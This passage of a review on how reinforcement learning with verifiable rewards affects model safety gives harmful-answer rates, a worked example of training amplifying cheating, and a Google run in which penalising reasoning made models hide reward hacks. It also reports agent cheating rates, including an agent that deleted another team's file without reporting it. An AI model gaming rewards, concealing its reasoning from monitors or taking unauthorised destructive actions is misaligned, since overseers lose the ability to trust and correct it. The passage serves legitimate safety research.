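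The average hides a difference between the models. Combining the five sets, with each prompt counted equally, gives these rates of harmful answers:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
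| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialized maths model that gave harmful answers to most of the prompts even before RLVR and so had little safe behaviour to lose. The rate of harmful answers rose in the other four RLVR runs. Three of those increases are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the 4-point increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is probably real. That model started with the lowest rate of harmful answers, so its result is the most relevant to whether RLVR preserves existing safety training.

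Even so, RLVR did far less damage than SFT to the same 32-billion-parameter model. One likely reason is that the example answers used for SFT may never include a refusal, while RLVR adjusts the model's own answers. The tests left out system messages and the usual chat format, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect training to preserve safety. They start from a result, also used in DPO, that training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. They group the answers into paths and treat each path's chance of success as its reward. If safe and unsafe paths succeed equally often, training should leave the balance between them unchanged.

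That condition is plausible for school mathematics, but it fails when cheating makes success more likely. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts at a programming task, and cheating attempts pass the tests 90% of the time while honest ones pass 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.5/0.1), or 148, so the share of cheating attempts rises from 10% to 94%. If both kinds of attempt passed equally often, the share would stay at 10%.

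The researchers derive a limit on how much safety can change when the condition fails, but it can be too loose to help. In this example, the limit is 2.8, although a share cannot change by more than 1. The theory is therefore compatible both with the experiments that found little change in harmfulness after training on maths, where a dangerous answer has no advantage, and with those that found serious misconduct after training on tasks that reward cheating.

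Developers can also use RLVR to improve safety directly. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a verifier that labels a model's final response as safe or unsafe and checks whether it is a refusal. A response earns the reward only if it is safe and meets a helpfulness requirement, which stops the model from scoring well by refusing everything.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models often write about their shortcuts before taking them, so developers can catch cheating that the final answer does not reveal. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, because a penalty for reward hacking also applied to what it wrote there.

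Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

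If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Developers who checked only the model's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it was cheating less.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the first run. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

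The experiment used a reward with an added penalty, whereas most RLVR does not score the reasoning at all. But it shows that a stricter reward can reduce honesty if the model can satisfy the new check by writing less about what it is doing. It was a single small run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

### Cheating rates in current models

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

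The range across all the models was much wider. InternetUA gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Faisal (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than fooling a verifier. It includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

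These figures show that frequent cheating is avoidable, since some of the most capable models rarely cheat. Whether RLVR caused the differences is unclear because the models also differ in size, pre-training data, preference learning and the quality of their training tasks, and developers do not publish enough detail to separate these factors. Even among Google's three models, the rate ranges from 8.0% to 62.8%. A low rate could come from better verifiers, training against cheating, or less reinforcement learning on tasks that allow it. Measuring the effect of RLVR would require testing the same model just before and just after that stage, as Shi and colleagues did for unanswerable questions.

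### What surveys report about these effects

The general surveys of reinforcement learning for language models have little room for findings like these. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues focus on performance. Wang and colleagues organize their revised survey around a formula that explains well how a method changes a model's probabilities but leaves no separate place for changes in the model's conduct.

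Timing explains some of the gap. The first two surveys appeared in September 2025, four months after the study of unanswerable questions but before Anthropic's study and the tests by Cho and colleagues. Wang and colleagues revised their survey in 2026, when all three pieces of research were available.

*Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a dedicated review by Cheng Wang, Yue Liu and colleagues, covers much more than the general surveys. It sorts the research into risks, attacks and defences. The risks include complying with harmful requests and misbehaving as an agent. The attacks include prompts that make a model reason for far too long, hidden triggers that corrupt its reasoning, and jailbreaks, which try to get around its safety training. The defences include safety training with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, changes to how the model reasons while answering,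 and separate models that screen its output.

That review covers reasoning models regardless of how they were trained, so it describes what can go wrong better than it shows how much RLVR contributed. It also dates from April 2025, before the main before-and-after experiments. Tu and colleagues come closer to connecting the two subjects because they discuss RLVR's drawbacks together with its gains. They report that models abstain less often and are poorly calibrated, and they warn that long written reasoning gives attackers more to exploit and can reveal private information or confidential instructions.

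The general surveys explain in detail how GRPO raises accuracy on contest mathematics, but they don't mention that the same training can make a model stop saying "I don't know". They also leave out how much the outcome depends on choices outside the algorithm, such as including some unanswerable problems or telling the model that a shortcut is allowed. Tu and colleagues recommend that researchers report abstentions and calibration alongside accuracy, and consider stopping training when calibration gets worse even if the reward is still rising.
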